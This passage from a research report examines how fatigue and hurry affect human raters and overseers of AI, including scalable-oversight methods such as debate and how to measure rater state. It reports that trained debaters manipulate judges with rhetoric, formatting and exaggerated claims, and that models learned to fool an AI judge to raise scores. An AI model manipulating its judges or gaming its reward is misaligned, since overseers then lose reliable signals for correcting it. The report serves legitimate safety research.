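- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The evidence suggests that people can have these abilities and still fail to use them. Every Claude Code tester could have refused the dangerous command, but 86% didn't. Participants in the heart-sound trial were free to disregard the AI. They also had detailed figures on its accuracy, but these described its performance before it began to fail and may have led them to trust it for too long.

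Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Telling Mackworth's observers to be especially attentive did not stop their performance from declining, though nobody has shown that a warning about automation bias would fail in the same way. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for instance, decides how many cases each doctor reviews in an hour.

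Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a 2026 commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight by clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Article 14 covers knowledge and intervention in some detail. It requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks and context, but doesn't set a minimum time per decision, limit workload or require breaks.

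The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Wolfe's pairs of searchers did no better at finding rare targets, but they worked together, and separate checks could work better. Two people may still make the same mistake if both see the system's match first, or if both have just confirmed a hundred correct matches.

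Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. When the AI was working well, their participants scored 81% and the AI alone scored 90%, so they missed the first standard. They also missed the second once the AI began to fail, because participants who had first answered without it would have done better by keeping those answers.

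## Oversight proposals that rely on an attentive human judge

Some AI work is too long or too specialized for a person to review directly, unlike the commands and heart sounds in the previous section. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind point out that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so people can't judge it quickly. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let people supervise such work by judging something smaller.

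### Debate, amplification and critique

In debate, two AI systems defend different answers, and a person decides who won. Training then rewards the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that recommends vacations. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no reply, Bali wins. The judge doesn't have to consider every other objection to Bali, because a skilled opponent would have raised a stronger one if it existed.

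In iterated amplification, people split a hard question into parts they can answer, and a model learns to give answers consistent with the combined result. For example, to find out whether a drug trial is sound, one person might check whether the researchers assigned patients at random, and another might check whether they followed their original plan.

AI-assisted critique is simpler. One AI looks for flaws in another's answer, and a person checks whether those flaws are real. It resembles a debate that stops after the first objection, which may be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with AI judges. A post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

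All three proposals make assumptions about the person:

| Assumption | Debate | Amplification | AI-assisted critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Judges the disputed point better than chance | Is right about nearly every part | Can tell a real flaw from an invented one |
| Errors | Don't favor the dishonest side | Don't all push the final answer the same way | Don't favor whatever the critic claims |
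| Time | Enough to follow both sides | Enough for each part | Enough to check the flaw, not just read about it |
| Standards | The same argument wins on any day | "Sound" means the same thing in every part | A flaw counts as serious on any day |

A tired or hurried judge could violate any of these. Time pressure is probably the biggest threat to critique. According to the post, a judge should use a critique as a chance to verify, not as testimony. In the alien-patient experiments, timers made people more likely to accept an AI's bad advice.

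### Ten steps that must all be right

Small losses of accuracy matter most in amplification. If an answer depends on ten steps and a person gets each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, all ten will be right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. A three-point drop in per-step accuracy, which a spot check of single steps could easily miss, more than doubles the share of wrong answers.

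If three people judged every step and the majority decided, accuracy would rise from 95% to 99.3% per step, and to 93% over the whole chain. This takes three times as many judgments, and it helps less if the three people are tired at the same time.

In a chain, though, errors that cluster do less harm than scattered ones. Suppose a person averages 95% accuracy because they make no mistakes on half of their days and are 90% accurate on the others. If they finish each ten-part chain within a day, 67% of the chains will be entirely right, compared with 60% if the same errors are spread evenly. Sending the ten parts to ten people on different shifts would lose this small advantage.

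An argument can be made to tolerate some mistakes by the judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If 66 of them do, a judge who is 95% accurate on each paper, with independent errors, will almost always reach the right verdict. If only 50 do, a single mistake can reverse the verdict, and the judge will be right only about 58% of the time. Li and colleagues propose rules under which a debater can win by showing that the opponent's argument is too sensitive to small errors like these.

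Those rules offer much less protection against errors that all go the same way. Suppose only 33 of the 99 papers support the claim, but a hurried judge wrongly counts a third of the other 66 as support. The judge would then count 55 papers in favor and 44 against, and accept a false claim.

### One disputed point

Debate can need far fewer human judgments than amplification. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyze a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with m steps, the judge reads at most about log₂(m) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. A well-rested judge could do that at the start of the day, so if the result also held for ordinary arguments, debate would remove one of the main causes of fatigue.

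Errors also don't multiply across steps, so a judge who is right about the disputed step 95% of the time gets the whole debate right 95% of the time. But the debaters choose which step to dispute. Suppose an honest debater writes out 1,000 correct steps, and the judge would wrongly reject 20 of them. The judge's average accuracy is 98%, but an opponent who can predict any one of those 20 will win by disputing it. The proof rules this out by assuming that the judge makes no checking mistakes.

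Fatigue could make a judge get more steps wrong. Training rewards whatever wins most often against the people who supply the verdicts. If many of them are in a hurry, arguments that work on hurried people will win more often, so a debater could learn to use them without knowing whether a particular judge is tired or rushed. Nobody seems to have tested this with human judges, but debaters have exploited other human limits. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, describes earlier human experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

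### Superjudges

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists because progress in machine learning can't settle whether people are good enough judges. They expected a strong judge in a debate to follow arguments that the judge could never have invented, but a weak one to reward the debater who best exploited the judge's biases. Debate might therefore work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. They called this just an intuition, and noted that the threshold could vary widely between questions.

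"AI Safety via Debate" proposed testing debate without any AI, by having two people argue in front of a third. In the prototype, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or dog, while the judge saw only a single pixel that each side revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won. In an informal debate between computer scientists, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In later debates, the judge could ask questions.

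Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events unusually well. They asked whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another, whether training improves it and whether teams do better. These questions are mostly about lasting ability. Superforecasters stayed accurate for years, but that doesn't show how well they would do in the sixth hour of judging debates. If judges must meet some threshold of ability, someone who meets it in the morning could fall below it by evening.

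### Which errors the theory tolerates

Irving returned to the problem with Benjamin Hilton, a colleague at the UK AI Security Institute, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025). They treat the human judge as a source of answers that may vary when someone asks the same question again. In their theory, a debate protocol can tolerate random errors by asking a question several times, but to get around a systematic error it has to reach the answer through other questions.

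A rater's state could produce either kind of error. Suppose rested judges answer a question correctly 80% of the time and tired judges only 40%, because tired people tend to be persuaded by the same bad argument. If half of the judgments come from tired people, the average accuracy is 60%, and a large enough majority vote will still give the right answer. If more than three quarters come from tired people, the average falls below 50%, and adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely.

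Hilton and Irving sketch a way to handle a judge who is systematically wrong about a small share of questions when nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. A claim that survives doesn't depend on any small set of human answers, but some true claims will fail. One reader of their post objected that all the answers that bear on a question may be a tiny fraction of the total, so the attacker could overrule every one of them.

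The protocol also depends on which questions the developer uses to measure ε. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2,000 of 100,000 ordinary questions, or 2%. If trained debaters steer toward those 2,000, the judge could be wrong almost every time in a debate, even though the 2% figure was accurate for ordinary questions. Hilton and Irving point out that developers can at least see which questions the trained debaters ask. They could then estimate the error rate on those questions by giving some of them to larger, more expert teams with more time.

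This would also be a way to learn how much hurry harms judgments, but giving raters more time means they make fewer of them. The UK AI Security Institute lists limited attention as one cause of systematic error, and treats it as an open question whether longer reflection helps enough to make up for the lost judgments. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also name limited attention and throughput as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

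### Experiments with fresh judges

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, but that later debates did better than a single AI adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

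The adviser in such comparisons often has to argue for a wrong answer, which makes it easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared assisted judges with people who could consult a strong model that was free to give its own answer. In two studies, the assisted judges did no better overall.

Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the main debate group, 38 of 92 people (41%) were right before reading a debate and 53 (58%) afterward. Nineteen people corrected a mistake and four abandoned a correct answer. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a discussion. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit. People who heard from a single adviser became much more confident but no more accurate.

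Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway judges who read two AIs' arguments about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early piece of information. These tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

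People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They may just be better judges, so the comparison doesn't show that noticing a trick helps people resist it. If noticing does help, tired judges who notice less may be easier to manipulate.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the gap may mean that judges strongly favored the first speaker and could barely tell who was right, or it may just mean that two of the stories were harder to solve.

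Both studies took care to keep their judges attentive:

| | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges kept for analysis | 507 of about 690 | 369 of 400 |
| Debates per judge | One | One |
| Length | Up to 600 words per debate | About 15 minutes for the whole session |
| Pay | £16.93 an hour on average in the main debate group | $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict |
| Precautions | Attention check, very fast workers removed | Minimum time for each speech, very fast readers removed |

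These precautions make sense for testing whether debate can work at all, but they remove fatigue and hurry from the experiment. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words to hold people's attention. Liu and colleagues recorded their judges' confidence and experience but do not list tiredness among their measures. The people they removed for reading too fast may be the most similar to raters working to a quota.

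The results therefore describe how people judge their first debate of the day and can't show how the same people would judge their thirtieth. Even the fresh judges got about four in ten answers wrong in one study. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models in place of human judges, which allows much larger experiments but leaves out human fatigue.

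### A few careful judgments

Developers may not need many human verdicts. A small group of rested, well-paid people could judge a few hundred debates carefully, and developers could use their verdicts to train or check an AI judge that handles the rest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect something close to this, with AI judges providing the training signal while people design the rules of debate, audit the results and improve the rules.

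Their experiments show why the audits would matter. They trained models on competition mathematics problems with known answers and used an AI judge to score the solutions. In every setup without a debate opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, so its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding an opponent that criticized each solution closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the AI judge alone and the best with known answers. But the opponent also tried to manipulate the judge, using bold type, capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic" flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of its messages because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit.

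A few careful judgments are enough only if the people making them are accurate. Rest may prevent some errors, but it doesn't supply missing expertise, as the fresh judges in Carro's study show. AI judges are sometimes more accurate than people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), however, people outperformed AI judges on questions about stories that neither could read. Where the AI judge is better, a disagreement with a human auditor may well be the auditor's mistake.

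The auditors must also be able to find the AI judge's errors. If they check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to 10,000 wrong verdicts in a training run with a million. If the auditors overlook half of all errors, the limit rises to about 2%. They could overlook far more, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. When the AI judge is usually right, the auditors are also searching for rare errors, and they face the same temptation to approve as users of coding agents.

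Finally, the audited debates must resemble the ones the AI judge will later score. The debaters keep changing as they train, so an AI judge that passes an audit in March may face arguments in April that no auditor has seen. A small team could keep up by checking a new random sample every week, as long as its own standards don't drift.

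## Detecting the effects of rater state

Suppose a company finds that its raters label 90% of checkable items correctly just after a break and 85% three hours later. The raters may be getting tired, but the same drop could occur if the later items were harder, the guidelines or the AI model changed, raters settled on a different standard as they gained experience, or the most careful raters went home.

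### Designs that remove other explanations

It is much easier to separate these explanations if the company plans the comparison before the work starts.

| Other explanation | Design that removes it |
|---|---|
| The later items were harder | Each rater gets the items in a different random order |
| The guidelines, screen or AI model changed | Rested and unrested raters work at the same time under the same rules |
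| Raters gained experience | A daily draw decides who takes an early break, so both groups have similar experience |
| Some raters left | The analysis uses only sessions that lasted long enough to include early and late work |
| Raters have different tastes | Some raters see an item early in a session and others see it late |

Randomizing break times deals with several of these problems at once. Each morning, a company could randomly assign raters a break at 10:30 or at noon, then compare the labels the two groups produce between 11:00 and noon. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the break caused the difference. However, the break may have relieved boredom instead of tiredness. The comparison also fails if the most tired people in the late-break group stop working before noon.

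Randomizing item order doesn't stop earlier items from affecting how people judge later ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator scored the subjectivity of texts in a different random order. One annotator noticed that they tended to give texts lower scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024) also found that judgments depend on the order in which people see items. Shuffling spreads this effect over early and late work, so the effect adds noise rather than a trend that could be mistaken for fatigue.

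A small redesign of the screen can change labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when one screen asked about both offensive language and hate speech, but in 33.8% in another version of the task. A company that changed its screen halfway through a project could easily mistake the resulting shift in labels for a change in its raters.

Showing a rater the same item twice without warning controls for differences between items and between people. But even rested people contradict themselves, so these hidden repeats need a baseline. Suppose a rater gives the same answer 90% of the time when both viewings come early in a session, on different days, and 80% of the time when one comes early and the other late. Only the extra ten percentage points of disagreement could be due to the rater's state. The late viewing should come first for half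 of the items, because otherwise the effect of familiarity could be mistaken for fatigue.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used shuffled order and hidden repeats. Two experienced researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, and each also judged 80 hidden repeats. One annotator's standard changed between two batches labeled on different days but stayed steady within each batch. Fatigue that built up during a batch would have changed the standard gradually within it, so it is a poor explanation for the difference. The annotator may have been in a different mood on the second day or rethought what counts as annoying. The mix of items also changed, with papers from 2019 supplying 30% of the first batch and 20% of the second.

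### A regression for time since the last break

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. For items with known answers, a simple version is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × hours + rater + item + date

Here p is the probability of a correct label, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of being correct. "Hours" means hours since the rater's last break.

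- **a** is the starting level: the log odds for a typical rater, item and date immediately after a break.
- **b** is the change in the log odds with each hour of work. If b is −0.15, each hour multiplies the odds by e^(−0.15), or 0.86. A rater who starts at 90% will be at 85% after three hours.
- **rater** is a separate number for each person and represents lasting skill. Without it, careless people who rarely take breaks would make late work look worse even if nobody's accuracy changed.
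- **item** is a separate number for each item and represents how easy it is. Analysts can estimate it only if several people judge the item at different times since their breaks.
- **date** is a separate number for each calendar day. It absorbs anything that affected everyone that day, such as new guidelines, so that b comes from comparisons within days.

Analysts can't read b as the effect of fatigue if raters choose their own breaks. Raters who stop as soon as they feel tired will produce few labels while tired, which pushes b toward zero. A lunch break may also not relieve all the fatigue from a morning's work, so analysts may need another term for hours since the start of the shift. For preference labels without a right answer, they can replace "correct" with an outcome such as "chose the longer response". A positive b would then mean a growing preference for longer responses.

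*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) fitted a similar model to the work of 22 airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour without a break. It estimated the odds that a screener would catch a fake threat that the system had added to an X-ray of a real bag. At an average workload, each standard deviation of extra time on task multiplied those odds by 0.93, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 1.01) includes no change. When the workload was one standard deviation above average, the factor was about 0.81, which would lower the detection rate from roughly 84% to 81%. A model that assumed time had the same effect at every workload would have missed this difference.

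The screeners ended 129 of their 1,170 sessions early for their own reasons. If they stopped when they felt tired, the data from the last minutes of the hour would come disproportionately from screeners who still felt fresh. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues addressed a similar problem in their study of mammogram readers by repeating the analysis on only the sessions that reached a minimum length. The readers still sped up and called back fewer women.

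They also tried several definitions of a break, from a 10-minute gap to an eight-hour one. When readers started work after at least eight hours away, they called back about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% after any gap of 20 minutes or more. Short breaks apparently reset their standard only partly. An analyst who counts every 10-minute pause as a fresh start could therefore underestimate how much people's judgments change over a day.

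### How many judgments it takes

Seeded items, which are cases with known right answers hidden among real work, allow a company to measure accuracy directly. To compare accuracy in two conditions, it needs about this many seeded judgments in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two accuracy rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 judgments in each condition. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 200, and a fall to 88% takes about 3,800.

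It is hard to know which of these to plan for. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* found no published figures for how fatigue from the work itself affects performance on specific tasks, so its simulations had to assume a value.

The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. Suppose different people work in the two conditions, and each condition has 20 raters who each make 34 seeded judgments. Judgments by the same person tend to be alike, and if their correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 33 × 0.05 = 2.65. The company then needs about 1,800 judgments in each condition, from 53 raters instead of 20. Having the same people work in both conditions avoids much of this increase, because lasting differences between raters cancel out.

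Studying rare dangers takes much more reviewing. If one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers would have to judge 680,000 actions in each condition to encounter 680 dangerous ones, and someone would have to identify those. Adding artificial dangers to 1% of the actions reduces this to 68,000, which is still 680 working days for reviewers who handle 100 a day. The Claude Code experiment, which planted one dangerous command per person, was feasible partly because the effect was so large. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% takes only about 100 judgments in each condition.

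A company could save time by planting more dangerous test items, but reviewers who see one every few minutes will start to expect them. The test would then not show how they perform in their normal work, where dangerous items are rarer.

### False threats in real baggage

Airports have used seeded items for years. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. Under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must get more training.

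In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the largest analysis of such scores, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, which they consider ideal for decisions about individuals, took between 357 and 728 images, depending on the period.

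The scores also predicted performance against real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the smuggled item. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected images, so the scores overstate how many real threats they would catch.

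The average screener saw 345 false threats in six months, or about two a day. The six-month total is plenty for measuring lasting skill, but two a day is far too few to show whether a particular person was tired on a particular afternoon. A company studying rater state would have to pool results from many people at the same point in their shifts.

Seeded images can also be too easy or look fake. Reliability fell over the four years as average scores rose, because screeners who catch nearly everything are hard to tell apart. The screeners may have improved or come to recognize the stored images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. A third had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images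 with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

Seeding can also change the performance it is supposed to measure. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two rare letters, and the researchers inserted extra displays, 80% of which contained the same one of those letters. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The improvement didn't depend on telling people whether they had been right. Similarly, seeding an agent's requests with commands that delete folders might make reviewers better at catching deletions but no better at catching leaked passwords. The company's catch rate would then overstate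 how well its reviewers protect it.

Feedback can also mislead a screener, who may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system confirms that a suspicious object isn't one of its fake threats. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the covert tests.

The airport records don't include false alarms, so they can't be used to separate a screener's sensitivity from their criterion. A company that tests reviewers should also seed harmless actions that look suspicious, to measure false alarms. With preference labels, it can seed pairs in which one response contains a definite factual error, but this measures how well raters spot errors and won't detect a change in their taste.

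### Signals in ordinary work logs

Companies can also look for signs of tiredness or hurry in records they already have. This adds no work for raters, but each sign has other possible causes.

Response times can be used to detect extreme cases. Someone who submits a verdict on a thousand words after five seconds can't have read them. Moderate changes in speed are harder to interpret, because the English mammogram readers sped up by about a quarter with no fall in cancer detection, and the Setswana annotators' speed was only weakly related to their agreement. A slow response may mean that the rater was checking carefully or had taken a break.

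Psychologists who study exams combine response time with accuracy to identify rapid guessing. Their models treat a person's answers as a mixture of quick guesses and real attempts. With two options:

P(correct) = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × p

Here g is the share of guesses and p is the accuracy of real attempts. A rater who is 90% accurate when trying but guesses on a tenth of items will be right 86% of the time, and so will a rater who tries on every item but has become slightly worse at the task. Response times help distinguish the two, because the guesser's mistakes should be concentrated among the fastest answers. The models miss raters who guess slowly. They also miss a tired rater who quickly picks the longer response each time, if longer responses are better often enough to keep accuracy above chance.

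Long runs of identical labels can reveal a rater who keeps clicking the left-hand response. Since run length also depends on how often a rater uses each label, an analyst should shuffle the rater's labels from the same day many times and check whether the real runs are longer than those in the shuffled data. This check won't detect a rater who alternates between left and right without reading, because alternating produces no long runs.

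For preference labels, Liu and colleagues recommend checking raters against themselves with hidden repeats, which add a little work but require no expert. They calculate the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice as:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here, η is the share of items a rater judges carefully, and δ measures how much a careful rater still varies. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful will agree with themselves 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items will do so 86% of the time. Comparing a rater's labels with an expert's would take roughly 100 to 500 items per rater on three of the four datasets studied, because so many of the comparisons were close. Self-agreement detects random error but not consistent bias, since a rater who always picks the more flattering response will agree with themselves perfectly.

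Analysts can look for change points, dates on which the mix of labels suddenly shifts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether these dates coincide with new guidelines, a new model version or a change in the contractor's policy, and whether many raters shift together. They would also use timestamps to reconstruct sessions and calculate how much of each rater's recent work involved sensitive topics. Labels that stayed stable after accounting for topic, model and guidelines would count against their hypothesis. But fatigue that builds up every afternoon and disappears overnight may not produce a change point, because the average may stay the same from day to day.

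### Auditing the finished model

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's labeling logs, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking a finished model's responses instead. They would look for emotional validation, which they suspect strained raters favor.

Their audit uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma and grief, loneliness and relationship loss, neutral requests for information, and ambiguous safety cases, such as a user who mentions suicidal thoughts. The auditor collects at least five responses to each prompt because a model's answers vary. The auditor then repeats the test without the system prompt, the standing instructions that can change a model's tone.

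Software sorts the sentences in each response into validation, questions and redirection, which means suggesting ways to cope, sources of help or practical steps. One measure is:

validation-to-redirection ratio = (V + 1) / (R + 1)

V and R are the numbers of validating and redirecting sentences, and adding one avoids dividing by zero. A response with five validating sentences and one suggestion scores 3, while one with two of each scores 1. Other measures include how early validation begins and how closely the response mirrors the user's emotional language. For the prompts about distress, the auditor also compares the model's responses with people's replies on peer-support forums. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that people on these forums often favor validation too, so the comparison could hide excessive validation by the model.

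Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strain on raters would raise validation mainly on prompts about distress, whereas general training for warmth would raise it everywhere. They acknowledge that differences in training data, goals or system prompts could produce the same pattern. The contrast is weak evidence of strain because even calm, well-rested raters might want a chatbot to comfort a grieving person more than someone asking about train times.

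A planned pilot would compare three versions of an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, taken before preference training, after it and after the final stage. Five responses to each prompt would give 3,000 in total. The pilot would first check that the measures are reliable and drop any that fail, then test whether the gap between distress and neutral prompts differs across the three versions.

The pilot can't establish that rater strain caused any difference between the three versions, because they differ in data and training methods as well as stage of training. Validation might also rise after preference training because GPT-4o, which supplied some of the ratings, passed on its own style, and the pilot couldn't identify the source of that style. Finding no rise wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, since nobody knows whether strained raters influenced any of the models. To establish a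 cause, researchers would need records of individual raters or an experiment that changes raters' conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because of the risk of retraumatizing people.

### Asking raters and monitoring them

The simplest way to learn whether raters are tired is to ask them, but their answers may not reflect how well they are working. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had baggage screeners do a simulated task for an hour, with or without breaks. Breaks reduced distress but had no effect on performance. In a 2023 field study by Buser and colleagues, 15 screeners said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, although at an average workload their detection did not reliably fall over the hour. Raters' reports of fatigue are a good reason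 to offer a break, but seeded items are a better way to measure performance.

Raters may also hide their tiredness if they think they could lose work by admitting it. Anonymous surveys reduce this fear, but then nobody can match the answers to the labels. An outside researcher could instead hold the codes that link each rater's answers to their labels, and give the company only group results.

Physiological monitoring does not depend on what raters are willing to say. A wristband can record heart rate, and a camera can track eye movements or drooping eyelids. But a faster heartbeat may come from stress, coffee or a flight of stairs, and eye tracking can show that someone looked at both responses but not that they understood them. The measurements may also reveal an illness or pregnancy that a rater has chosen to keep private.

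The EU's AI Act bans workplace systems that infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety purposes. Its introductory text treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. A system that detects sleepiness may therefore be legal where one that detects anxiety is not, though data protection law applies to both.

Monitoring could also create the stress it is meant to detect. A rater who thinks they will lose their next contract over one slow hour has reason to feel threatened and to hurry. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners for their scores on false threats. A company could test for this by randomly choosing half of its raters for close monitoring, putting the same seeded items into everyone's work and comparing the two groups' accuracy and reported stress.

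The company can avoid much of this intrusion if it only wants to know whether labels get worse late in a shift. It can replace names with codes, group seeded items by hours since the last break and keep individual scores away from managers. With two seeded items a day, managers could learn almost nothing from those scores about a person's state on a given afternoon anyway.

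## Preventing and correcting the effects

A company whose labels get worse late in a shift can change the work or adjust the labels afterward. Adjusting labels is cheaper, but it can't recover a careful judgment that nobody made. Changing the work takes time and money, and the evidence that it makes people feel less tired is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate.

### Breaks and session limits

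*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples, totaling 2,335 people, to study breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks raised vigor by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced fatigue by 0.35, but had no reliable effect on overall performance. The New Daily's *micro breaks still a mystery* (2022) quotes the study's conclusion that people may need longer breaks to recover from more cognitively demanding tasks. Comparing two long answers is probably such a task, so evaluators may need longer breaks too.

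Research in demanding jobs has also often measured how workers feel. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomized study in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation felt less tired afterward. Driving examiners who took breaks between tests were less distressed at the end of an eight-hour day. Neither result shows that breaks reduced mistakes, and the baggage screeners discussed earlier performed no better with them.

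Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested breaks on 270 submissions from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 for each combination of task and break. Some workers got a comic to read, some could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and the rest got no break. The researchers kept pay equal across the groups. Their regression implies these average numbers of completed tasks:

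| Task | No break | Gambling game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging database entries | 13 | 17 (could be chance) | 36 |
| Identifying images | 48 | 22 | 71 (could be chance) |

The game drove people away from the quick image task, perhaps because it took more effort than the work. Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but not by enough to rule out chance. Breaks that lead people to stay longer could increase the number of labels they produce while tired, so a company shouldn't judge breaks by output alone.

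If accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 85% over three hours, a ten-minute break halfway through that fully restores it would reduce errors from 12.5 to 11.2 per hundred labels. The company would also collect about 6% fewer labels. The reduction in errors would be smaller if the break restored accuracy only partly. Session limits have somewhat better support than breaks, since the most accurate examiners in the study of spoken English tests worked in three two-hour sessions.

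Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies using AI agents rotate their overseers and train them to recognize signs of fatigue. The fresh overseer may not know, for example, that the agent copied a customer list an hour earlier, so the two overseers need some time together at the handover.

Companies can also divide the work into smaller pieces. *Break It Down* compared large tasks with sets of small ones in arithmetic, sorting and transcription. The small tasks took longer in total, but people did them better and preferred the experience. A rater could check the facts in two answers first and compare their usefulness later, though a mistake in the first step would carry over into the second.

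### Timers, pay and disturbing tasks

In the earlier drift-diffusion example, three hurried raters were less accurate together than one unhurried rater, so a short timer may save less than it seems to. A longer timer does little if raters lose money by using the extra time. At $2 per comparison, a rater earns $20 an hour by spending six minutes on each and $30 an hour by spending four. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but managers can bring it back with quotas. The GlobalLogic raters earned an hourly wage but still worked under timers.

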